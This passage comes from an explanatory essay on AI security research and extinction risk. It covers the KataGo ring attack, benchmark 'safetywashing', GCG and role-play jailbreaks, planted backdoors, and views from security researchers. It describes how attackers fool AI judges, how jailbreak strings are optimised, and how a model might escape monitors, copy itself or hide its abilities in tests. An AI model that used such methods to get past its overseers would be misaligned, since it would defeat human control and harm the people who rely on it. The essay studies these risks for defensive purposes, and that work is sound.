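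The team, which included Stuart Russell, trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network to see how it would respond, but had no access to its weights. The first successful attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a KataGo that played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing at such moments, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

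So they trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for it to play well beyond the level of the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

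The attacker played Go so badly that it lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would be almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs, training new attackers against each:

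| Repair | New attacker's win rate | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had practised against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, beat it 81% of the time when the program examined 512 positions per move. Most of the new attacks still used rings, in ways a human player would hardly distinguish from the old ones. One instead led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The different network was a vision transformer, which Tseng and colleagues tried because the usual design processes the board in small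 patches and might miss large rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the ring attacker against a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues report that such a hybrid was more robust but still vulnerable.

These results refute the claim that superhuman ability is enough to make a system robust, but they don't show that robustness is impossible. The repairs made KataGo harder to attack, and looking further ahead also helped. An attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move won only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think KataGo's training may explain its weakness, since a program that practises only against itself rarely meets a strategy it would not use. Language models learn from a much wider range of material, and the newest Gemini model resists prompt injection much better than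 its predecessors. FAR.AI, which employed several of the researchers behind both studies, had a stake in the argument that robustness would lag behind ability, but KataGo's developer and other Go players have reproduced the ring attack.

The most worrying detail for alignment is that the attackers were much weaker at Go overall than their victim and had a fraction of its training. A model in training may likewise be able to fool its judge without being more capable than the judge.

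### Does robustness research measure anything new?

Safety research reduces risk most clearly when it achieves something that ordinary progress would not. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore asked researchers to check whether a method improves safety more than it improves general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues applied a similar check to the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure safety. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety.

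They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into a single ability score using a statistical method called principal component analysis, and this score captured about 71% of the variation between the models. They then ranked the models by ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse. For image models, they measured ability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

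| Robustness test | What the model faces | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that confuse image models | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, rewording and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes to the wording | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that end in a computer-generated string | −28.4% |
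| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote and shared | −31.4% |
| PGD | Tiny pixel changes calculated to cause an error | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |

The first three tests mostly measure general ability. Scores on different ability tests correlate at 67.5% on average, and AdvGLUE correlates with ability about as closely. Its typos and rewording add little, since the ordinary questions it alters correlate with ability almost as strongly. Developers can expect to do better on such tests just by building larger models. Resistance to jailbreaks and calculated pixel changes did not improve with ability, so research on these problems could bring improvements that larger models alone would not.

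The negative correlations are weaker evidence that capable models are easier to attack. With only 26 chatbots, a correlation of about −30% could easily be chance. The image models in the pixel test had all received adversarial training, so that result may not apply to ordinary image models. The jailbreaks were reused from attacks on other models, and an attacker who adapted to each model would probably do better. The chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, before developers trained as heavily against jailbreaks as they do now.

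Ren and colleagues also found that two popular alignment benchmarks, which measure how much people like a chatbot's answers, correlated with ability at 79% and 62%. On this measure, resistance to jailbreaks is more clearly a safety property than alignment is. Their conclusion that theorising about alignment is a bad guide to safety research goes too far. People prefer correct and well-written answers, so these benchmarks were likely to follow ability, and neither tests whether a model is concealing a bad goal. Hendrycks, a co-author, had also been recommending work on robustness since 2021. Still, the finding is a good reason to distrust a company that cites such benchmarks as evidence of safety.

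### Jailbreaks bring the fields together

Until 2023, security researchers mostly attacked image classifiers and malware detectors, while alignment researchers mostly studied how to make language models behave as their developers intended. Chatbots gave the two fields a common subject. Developers had used alignment methods to train chatbots to be harmless, and in 2023 security researchers showed that they could still make the models misbehave.

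Some jailbreaks needed no technical skill. Users got chatbots to play a character that could "Do Anything Now", and Ren and colleagues tested 1,405 prompt templates of this kind. Other jailbreaks came directly from earlier work on images. GCG, which they also tested, adds a string of text to a forbidden request and uses the model's gradient to choose replacements for parts of the string until the model complies. One string can work for many different requests. Ren and colleagues call GCG a direct counterpart of PGD, which makes tiny changes to the pixels of an image.

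Chatbots were a real product with millions of users, so security researchers could answer the complaint that they studied hypothetical attackers. Alignment researchers learned that their training had changed how a model usually behaves without removing the behaviour they wanted to prevent. If the right string of characters can bring that behaviour back, an unfamiliar situation might do so too, without any attacker. This inference is plausible, but a situation that arises by chance is much less likely to trigger the behaviour than an input that someone has searched for.

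A jailbroken chatbot does what a person asks, so the immediate danger is misuse, and the jailbreak is not evidence that the model has dangerous goals of its own. Some of the people most worried about extinction have dismissed jailbreaks for this reason. Ren and colleagues quote one who argues that preventing misuse is pointless because "we all die" once anyone builds artificial general intelligence. That follows only if nobody can control such a system. If control is possible, it will probably depend on AI judges and monitors that face the same kind of attack.

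### A secure model with bad goals

The most obvious objection is that most robustness research has concerned tiny changes to images, such as those that make a model mistake a cat for guacamole. A system that acts to escape human control would be dangerous for reasons other than such mistakes. Ren and colleagues list a related argument, that a superintelligence would be unlikely to fall for such simple tricks.

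Hendrycks and his co-authors largely accept the point about images. In 2021 they urged researchers to study attacks that people can see and attacks that nobody has specified in advance. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika dropped the limit on the size of the change, because a system trying to fool a judge would not keep to it and there might be no human looking. The argument then survives, but much of the existing research becomes less relevant to it, because a defence that works only against tiny pixel changes is unlikely to protect a judge of essays, computer code or plans. The experience of testing defences is the main thing that carries over, and even that is limited. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini observes that researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in the field, and they still often get it wrong.

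A deeper objection is that security and alignment are different properties. An attacker can't change what a perfectly secure model does, but if the model's goals are bad, it will pursue them reliably. A robust judge makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize", which is true only if the model also has the values right. A judge that always scores flattery above honesty may be impossible to trick and still train other models to flatter.

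A model may learn the wrong goal even when the judge scoring it is robust and accurate. In the coin experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent correctly every time, but it still learned to go to the coin's usual location rather than to the coin.

Security research can also help by testing whether inspectors can find hidden behaviour. Attackers can plant a "backdoor" in a model, which makes it misbehave only when it encounters a secret trigger. For example, a face-recognition system might work normally except that it lets in anyone who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Hendrycks and Mazeika see this as a small-scale version of an AI system that behaves well until it can safely misbehave. Researchers can plant backdoors themselves and check whether their tools detect them, without waiting for a dangerous system to appear. But a goal that a model developed in training might leave different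 traces from behaviour that a researcher planted, so a tool that finds every planted backdoor could still miss it.

Robustness may also arrive too late. FAR.AI counts the problem as solved once nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, a standard that allows for many smaller failures. In 2023, it estimated a 20% chance of meeting this standard before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of meeting it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never meeting it. These guesses imply an 80% chance that developers will train the first transformative systems with judges that can be fooled.

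FAR.AI therefore preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when some of the judges fail, partly because many researchers were already working on robustness and had made only modest progress. Security engineers often take the same approach. They assume that an attacker will get through somewhere, and give each part of a system only the power it needs.

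## What do security researchers think of the extinction worry?

Nobody seems to have surveyed security researchers about extinction from AI, so the evidence is mostly what a few individuals have written and said. Two of the best known, Bruce Schneier and Nicholas Carlini, expect AI to do serious harm but doubt that it will kill everyone. They may not be typical, since most people who work in computer security have said nothing publicly about it.

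The closest survey, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), covered a different profession. Its 111 respondents mostly work or have worked in US national security, and only 16% listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10 million people before 2050, but a majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%.

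An AI agent that ran loose on the internet for a week would be outside human control, but people could recover from it. The respondents may therefore have had something much milder in mind than the permanent loss of control in the four-step argument. Their answers also varied widely, with the middle half between 15% and 75%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks, with support from the Future of Life Institute, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. This sample probably leans towards worry, so its low estimates of extinction are more informative than its high estimates of loss of control.

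### Schneier's second thoughts

Schneier signed the Statement on AI Risk, but two days after it appeared he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which seemed to him to belong in the same category. He thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He concluded that he should have paid more attention to that word, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

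The organisers had wanted people who disagreed about the details to be able to sign, but one of the world's best-known security experts signed without believing the statement's central claim, that AI poses a risk of extinction. He also agreed with three other commentators that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee.

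Schneier does worry about catastrophes from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. Picking a mechanical lock opens one door, but a burglar who finds a flaw in a popular electronic lock can open every door that has one. If a million cars use the same driving software, an attacker who learns to fool it could crash many of them at once, even if the software has no goals of its own. In a 2018 book, Schneier had written that he was less worried about AI than about the technologies that led to it, because an internet-connected car with a human driver already carries most of the security risks of a driverless one.

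He also expected plenty of warning. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines would arrive long before any that could threaten humanity. This is reassuring only if progress is gradual and people act on what they learn from the earlier machines. Security researchers warned for years that attackers could fool machine-learning models, and companies deployed vulnerable models anyway. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found national security practitioners evenly split on whether there would be reliable warning signs before AI reached roughly human-level ability, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

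In October 2023, Schneier and Nathan Sanders tried to explain why people who warn about AI so often talk past one another. Their essay, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, sorts them into camps by vocabulary. "Doomsayers" talk about safety, "reformers" about ethics and integrity, and "warriors" about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders argue that the underlying dispute is over who should hold power and who should answer for harm. They side mostly with the reformers and want stronger rules for corporations and a publicly run AI project to compete with private ones.

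The essay explains the vocabulary well but argues weakly against the extinction worry. It discusses the doomsayers' money and philosophy more than their reasons, and it links the worry to "longtermism", the view that the far future matters enormously. But someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can fear it without caring about the far future. The essay assigns "security" to the warriors, who mean the security of nations, and includes no camp for people who secure computers, which is Schneier's own profession.

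Schneier has since focused on power. In July 2026, he and Sanders argued in a Guardian article that the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies is society's greatest risk, according to Schneier on Security's *Essays in the Category "AI and Large Language Models"*. He also expects AI systems to hack far more than computer code. In 2022 he considered this mostly science fiction, "but not stupid science fiction". He now sees it more and more, without any major breakthrough in AI, according to Schneier on Security's *Latest Essays*.

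### Carlini changes his mind, partly

In 2019, OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2. Carlini went as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) writes that he was correct about GPT-2, but only because it was too incompetent to harm anyone. The people he argued against had been worried about what later models could do. He says he was right for the wrong reasons, which he thinks is worse than being wrong for the right ones.

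He wrote the essay to persuade his younger self. It argues that language models are dangerous mainly because they make harmful work cheap. For example, a scammer who wants to impersonate someone's boss convincingly may need hours or days to research the victim, so only rich targets are worth the trouble. A model could do the research in minutes for a tiny fraction of the cost. Surveillance has a similar limit, because governments have to pay people to watch, and those people, unlike a model, sometimes refuse or talk to the press.

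Carlini places these harms on one spectrum with extinction, according to how capable a model would have to be:

| Harm | Models needed, compared with those of early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Phishing and other attacks on a huge scale | Not much better |
| Mass surveillance | Probably a little better |
| Mass unemployment | Quite a bit better |
| One person causing a catastrophe, for instance with a bioweapon | Better than people at nearly every task |
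| AI systems eliminating humanity | Better than people at nearly every task |

He gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years if nobody intervened. He also expected companies to use models for work the models could not do reliably, causing millions of small mistakes that would add up to a large harm.

Carlini treats his own specialty as one threat among many. If a bank used a model to approve business loans, criminals might find a string of nonsense characters that made it approve fraudulent ones, then submit thousands of applications. A human reviewer would notice immediately. Carlini expects such weaknesses to last for the foreseeable future, but even a model that nobody could jailbreak could still be deceived. Someone who asks it to find a flaw in a program "so I can patch it" may be planning to exploit the flaw, and the model cannot check. If it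 refused every request that might help a criminal, it would refuse nearly everything.

Carlini argues that doom is "strictly less likely" than these other harms and would come strictly later, because it requires a more capable system that acts without human oversight. This is mostly right, since needing more conditions makes an outcome less likely, but "strictly" is too strong. New laws could prevent mass unemployment in a world that later lost control of its AI systems, so doom could happen without one of the harms Carlini expects first. A less likely harm can also deserve more effort if it is much worse. Carlini uses the ranking largely as advice on persuasion, and it works better that way. People who dismiss warnings about extinction may still take phishing seriously, and policies for the nearer harms could later be extended.

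Carlini names two ways this plan could fail. AI could go from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, leaving no time to learn from the smaller disasters, but he thinks this is unlikely. People could also get used to the smaller disasters instead of responding, even if they had enough time to respond. He takes this possibility seriously because laws change more slowly than technology.

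Carlini wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google DeepMind and joining Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) cites DeepMind's publication restrictions, rather than growing worry, as his reason for leaving. The company's leadership had made it increasingly hard to publish research on security flaws, which he believes should be open by default. He considered starting a non-profit or becoming a professor, but chose Anthropic because he could influence frontier models before their release, was better at technical work than at advising others, and could easily leave if it went badly. He did not expect full artificial general intelligence within two or three years, though he stressed how uncertain he was.

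By November 2025 he had moved further, and was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction, he says in *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), which is based on a keynote to language-model researchers. He mostly disagrees with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he urges researchers to answer its arguments scientifically instead of dismissing them as science fiction, since today's language models would have sounded like science fiction a few years earlier. He discloses that he would profit from Anthropic's success.

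The risks Carlini describes working on are jailbreaks that could help someone make a bioweapon and models that carry out cyberattacks. In both cases, the attacker is usually a person. He writes of models that pursue harmful goals of their own, "I don't know how to do research effectively in this area." Carlini has spent a decade breaking other people's defences and takes the extinction worry seriously, but he still can't find a way to apply his skills to it. That is a more telling criticism than ridicule would be, although it concerns how hard the problem is to study, not how likely it is.

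### Three meanings of "AI security"

Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported that experts universally agree on what AI security is, namely protecting models from outside threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoning. In practice, people use the term for at least three kinds of work:

| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Protecting AI systems from attack | Preventing a stranger's email from taking over a company's AI agent |
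| Using AI to attack or defend other systems | Finding flaws in widely used software before criminals do |
| Protecting AI laboratories from theft | Stopping a foreign state from copying a model's weights |

Harriet Farlow, who founded the Australian company Mileva Security Labs, works mainly on protecting AI systems. Farlow and Banfield argued in *The Case for Including AI Security in the 2030 Cyber Security Strategy*, a submission to the Australian government, that securing AI systems should count as an extension of cyber security. Carlini's recent work involves using AI to attack and defend. In *Feature Interview*, Gray (2026) describes Carlini's demonstration of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finding and exploiting flaws in popular open-source software. A year earlier, Carlini had passed over superhuman hacking in his essay because he thought its dangers were too obvious to need arguing.

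People worried about extinction tend to care most about the third meaning. At an event held by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND presented *The AI Security Landscape*. They urged better protection of frontier models against sophisticated attackers, including states, and warned that attackers could bypass a model's safety measures. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. Some of the same precautions could help against loss of control, because a barrier that stops a thief from copying the weights out also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out.

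Success at one kind of AI security work doesn't guarantee success at the others. A laboratory could guard its model weights perfectly and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. More spending on "AI security", when a politician or company promises it, could therefore mean tighter security at a few laboratories and no added protection for a hospital that uses their models.

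### Why few working defenders engage

A company employs a security team to stop ransomware, protect customers' data and satisfy regulators. The team's budget and training follow from those duties, none of which involves superintelligence. Jon Marler, who manages security at VikingCloud, complained in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) that people constantly ask whether AI will take over the world, but very few ask what happens to critical business information once they put it into an AI platform, or who owns it afterwards.

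Academics can have similar reasons. After Carlini gave a keynote at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference, a cryptographer asked why he was trying to recruit people who had not caused the problem and wanted to work on "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admits he has no great answer.

Defenders are also tired of hype. Vendors have described security products as "AI" for years, and buyers have learned to discount the claims. One practitioner told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that AI companies keep promising that everything is possible while their models "fail drastically" in national security work. Discounting a sales pitch is sensible, but it can lead people to repeat Carlini's mistake at the GPT-2 dinner, when he judged a warning about future models by the weakness of the current one.

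Security researchers also find the language unfamiliar. In March 2025, Amir Sadovnik of Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened a talk at Purdue University's security seminar, *What do we mean when we talk about AI Safety and Security?* (2025), with a report for the US State Department that compared the risks of advanced AI to those of weapons of mass destruction. A corporate defender who doesn't find the term "misalignment" useful would recognise an insider threat, meaning a trusted employee with wide access who works against the organisation. Much of the worry about misaligned agents can be described as an insider threat, though an AI agent could also make many copies of itself, which an employee cannot do.

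Some defenders may also know too little about machine learning to judge the argument. In *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* (Pandagle, 2026), Farlow says that most AI security failures begin with a gap in understanding, not a technical fault. Her company's business depends on that gap, but the claim is plausible because many security teams took on AI only recently.

These reasons explain why security researchers say so little about extinction from AI despite having useful skills, but they have no bearing on whether AI could cause it. The researchers' silence is therefore poor evidence of either agreement or disagreement.

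### No attack path to test

The best objection from security researchers is that extinction scenarios lack a concrete path for an attack. In the version Axios published in September 2026, a rogue system evades oversight, copies itself and attacks infrastructure. The scenario doesn't explain how the system would do any of this, so engineers have no specific weakness to fix.

*AI 2027* does describe its catastrophic ending in detail. An AI system secretly spreads biological weapons through major cities in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Carlini finds the story coherent but quite unlikely. Details give researchers something to test, such as whether a model can help design a pathogen, but each added detail also makes the whole story less probable and easier to dismiss.

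Others object to how people worried about extinction define the danger. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher who studies attacks on models, said in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* that artificial general intelligence is of course bad if it means extreme intelligence, generality and autonomy combined. But he thought very few laboratories were trying to build fully autonomous systems. The reply to Etzioni's similar objection in 2016 still applies, since autonomous systems are profitable. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, examined 81 papers for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* (2026), he argues that computer scientists aren't qualified to predict what will happen to society. That argument would apply equally to computer scientists who predict that society will be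 fine.

The reply to the demand for an attack path is that security engineers already plan for attackers whose methods they don't know. When they isolate a payroll server from the internet, they don't know which flaw an intruder might find. They describe the intruder's abilities and aims, then limit the damage that any such intruder could do. Cryptographers go further and try to show that no attacker with a given amount of computing power could succeed by any method. Nobody predicted the ring attack on KataGo, so anyone who had insisted on seeing a specific attack first would have declared the program secure.

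This reply is sound only if the attacker has limits. Cryptographers state how much computing power they assume an attacker has. A superintelligence that can do anything would defeat every defence, so imagining one doesn't help an engineer choose between defences. People who want security engineers to plan for a rogue AI system have to say what it couldn't do, such as break standard encryption or run without large numbers of chips.

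Some invented numbers show what a useful threat model might look like. Suppose a route to catastrophe has five steps, each with an even chance of success. The chance that the whole route works is about 3%, so a sceptic can reasonably dismiss it. But if there were 20 such routes and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 47%:

$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.5^5)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

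Refuting one story therefore does little to refute the worry. But the routes would not be independent, because nearly all of them require the system to get past the people and programs that monitor it. If the chance of that were 5%, the combined chance of those routes could not exceed 5%, however many there were.

Security researchers know how to test that shared step. They can put a model in a restricted environment, tell it to get out, and measure how often it succeeds and how often monitors detect the attempt. A model that fails might be hiding its abilities, and one that succeeds has completed only the first part of a route to catastrophe, but either result is more informative than another imagined scenario. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. About a quarter of respondents thought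 this difficult or impossible, while 48% said it depends entirely on implementation.

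## Does talk of extinction draw attention and money away from security?

There is little evidence that it does. In the one large set of experiments on the question, reading about extinction did not make people noticeably less worried about present harms, and donors who fear extinction have paid researchers to study attacks on AI models. Most of the people who complain of distraction work on AI ethics rather than security. They have more reason to complain than security researchers do, because safety research has overtaken theirs and the British government has dropped one of their main concerns. However, talk of extinction is not clearly to blame for either change.

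### The complaint

About a month after the Statement on AI Risk appeared in 2023, Nature objected to it in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said the idea also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

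Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar argument in response to Hinton's warnings. They asked people to notice when science fiction is "dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which ethicists also blamed journalists for inviting such predictions.

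Critics repeated this complaint in 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. It argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future risks. After Coxon's posts that September, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and military AI while executives get rich. Marcus thought constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse.

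In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call the reasoning behind these criticisms the "distraction argument". The argument is that talent, funding and attention are limited, so effort spent on an unlikely but enormous future harm is not available for harms that already happen, often to marginalised people. This version is the easiest to test because it specifies three resources that could run short. None of these critics was mainly concerned with protecting AI systems from attack, but if their argument is right, security would lose resources in the same way as any other present-day problem.

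Some people who fear extinction do rank it above other dangers, as the critics say. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva (2026), *Whose Safety?*).

*Big bang, low bar* (2024), by the philosopher Huw Price, is the most thorough reply to the editorial. Price argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price treats that as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths. A careless person could use this reasoning to forbid almost anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe,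 but Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

Price is right that the editorial dismissed the risk too easily. But the principle implies only that a risk deserves some attention. We can't tell from it how much, or whether other problems would get less as a result. Price thinks people should care about both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan agree in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, and add that dealing with current problems could help to prevent extinction. Researchers can test whether people who hear about one danger keep caring about the other.

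### Attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

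Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have been lower than in the control group.

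| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

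(A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the adjustment allows for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made.)

Six of the seven changes were increases, but only one of those was statistically significant. The one decrease was the largest change and only just missed significance. It came from the second study, in which people who read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The larger third study did not replicate this. Based on its unadjusted p-value, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Talk of extinction may therefore make present harms seem slightly less serious, but a large effect is unlikely.

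Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, so sympathy for the extinction worry is unlikely to have influenced it. But no other team seems to have repeated the experiments, and they have clear limits. Five headlines are not much compared with months of news. People can rate every harm as serious, but a senator with time for one hearing has to choose. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the harms, which forces a choice, but the article reports effects only on the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi discuss present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and nobody has run the same test for poisoned models or hijacked agents.

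*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the charge of distraction is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat chatbots as human, accepts the result only as evidence against distraction in individuals. It points out that talk about extinction might still change how institutions set their agendas, fund research and choose experts.

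Talk of extinction may in any case draw little public attention away from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk had not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. Coxon's posts, ten months later, did hold people's attention for a while, but even in 2026 far more Americans were concerned about misinformation and privacy than about extinction.

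### What safety researchers study

Researchers have limited time, so if extinction had displaced other subjects, it should show in what they publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of research in November 2023 and followed the references of 11 influential papers. They narrowed some 2,800 results to 383 papers on AI safety and sorted these by the kind of risk they addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

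1. Noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data
2. Lack of monitoring, which includes models nobody can interpret
3. Systems that developers built to the wrong requirements
4. Lack of control, which includes misaligned goals
5. Unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. Adversarial attacks
7. Conditions that change after training
8. Undesirable behaviour, such as a system tampering with its own reward

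The papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last and smallest group. Judging by this list, extinction had not become the main topic of peer-reviewed safety research by 2023, and work on attacks was a modest but established part of it.

The search method helped produce this result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". Statisticians have long called a method robust if it copes with noisy data, so the search was bound to find many papers of that kind, while it would miss a paper that used only terms such as "attacks" and "security". They also left out online forums and most preprints, where people worried about extinction often publish, and they acknowledge these omissions. The review shows that the term "AI safety" covers a lot of ordinary engineering, but it can't show what the worried researchers were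 doing.

Silva's figures are more recent and use a much narrower definition of safety research. Silva had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The share of such papers rose from 0.5% (roughly 35 papers a year) to 6.4% (about 1,300) and overtook the share on ethics.

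Ethics research did not shrink as a result, at least in its own venues. According to Silva's counts, the three ethics conferences in the sample accepted 138 papers in 2020 and 459 in 2025. They grew slightly faster than the sample as a whole, which nearly tripled. One of the three did not take place in 2020, but the other two also outgrew the sample. Ethics researchers have lost prominence relative to safety researchers, which matters when governments look for advisers, but these figures do not suggest that they have lost the ability to publish.

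Security has fared rather well. Silva's definition of safety includes securing capable models, so research on jailbreaks presumably contributed to the growth. Silva also notes that frontier companies' safety frameworks mostly cover the same few dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for racial discrimination that would oblige the company to act, although Nvidia and Cohere include discrimination in theirs. Companies therefore treat cyberattacks as potentially catastrophic, but usually not bias.

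Silva mainly objects that this leaves out harm to Black people in particular. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Some of that gap follows from the definitions, since Silva classified papers on discrimination as ethics. But definitions also influence who gets invited to advise a government and which projects a donor will consider.

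In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety. Most researchers would say they agree, but in practice many treat the field as the study of future catastrophes. Robustness to attack usually clearly counts, while bias, privacy and misinformation are treated as marginal or outside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this boundary is arbitrary, since a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data.

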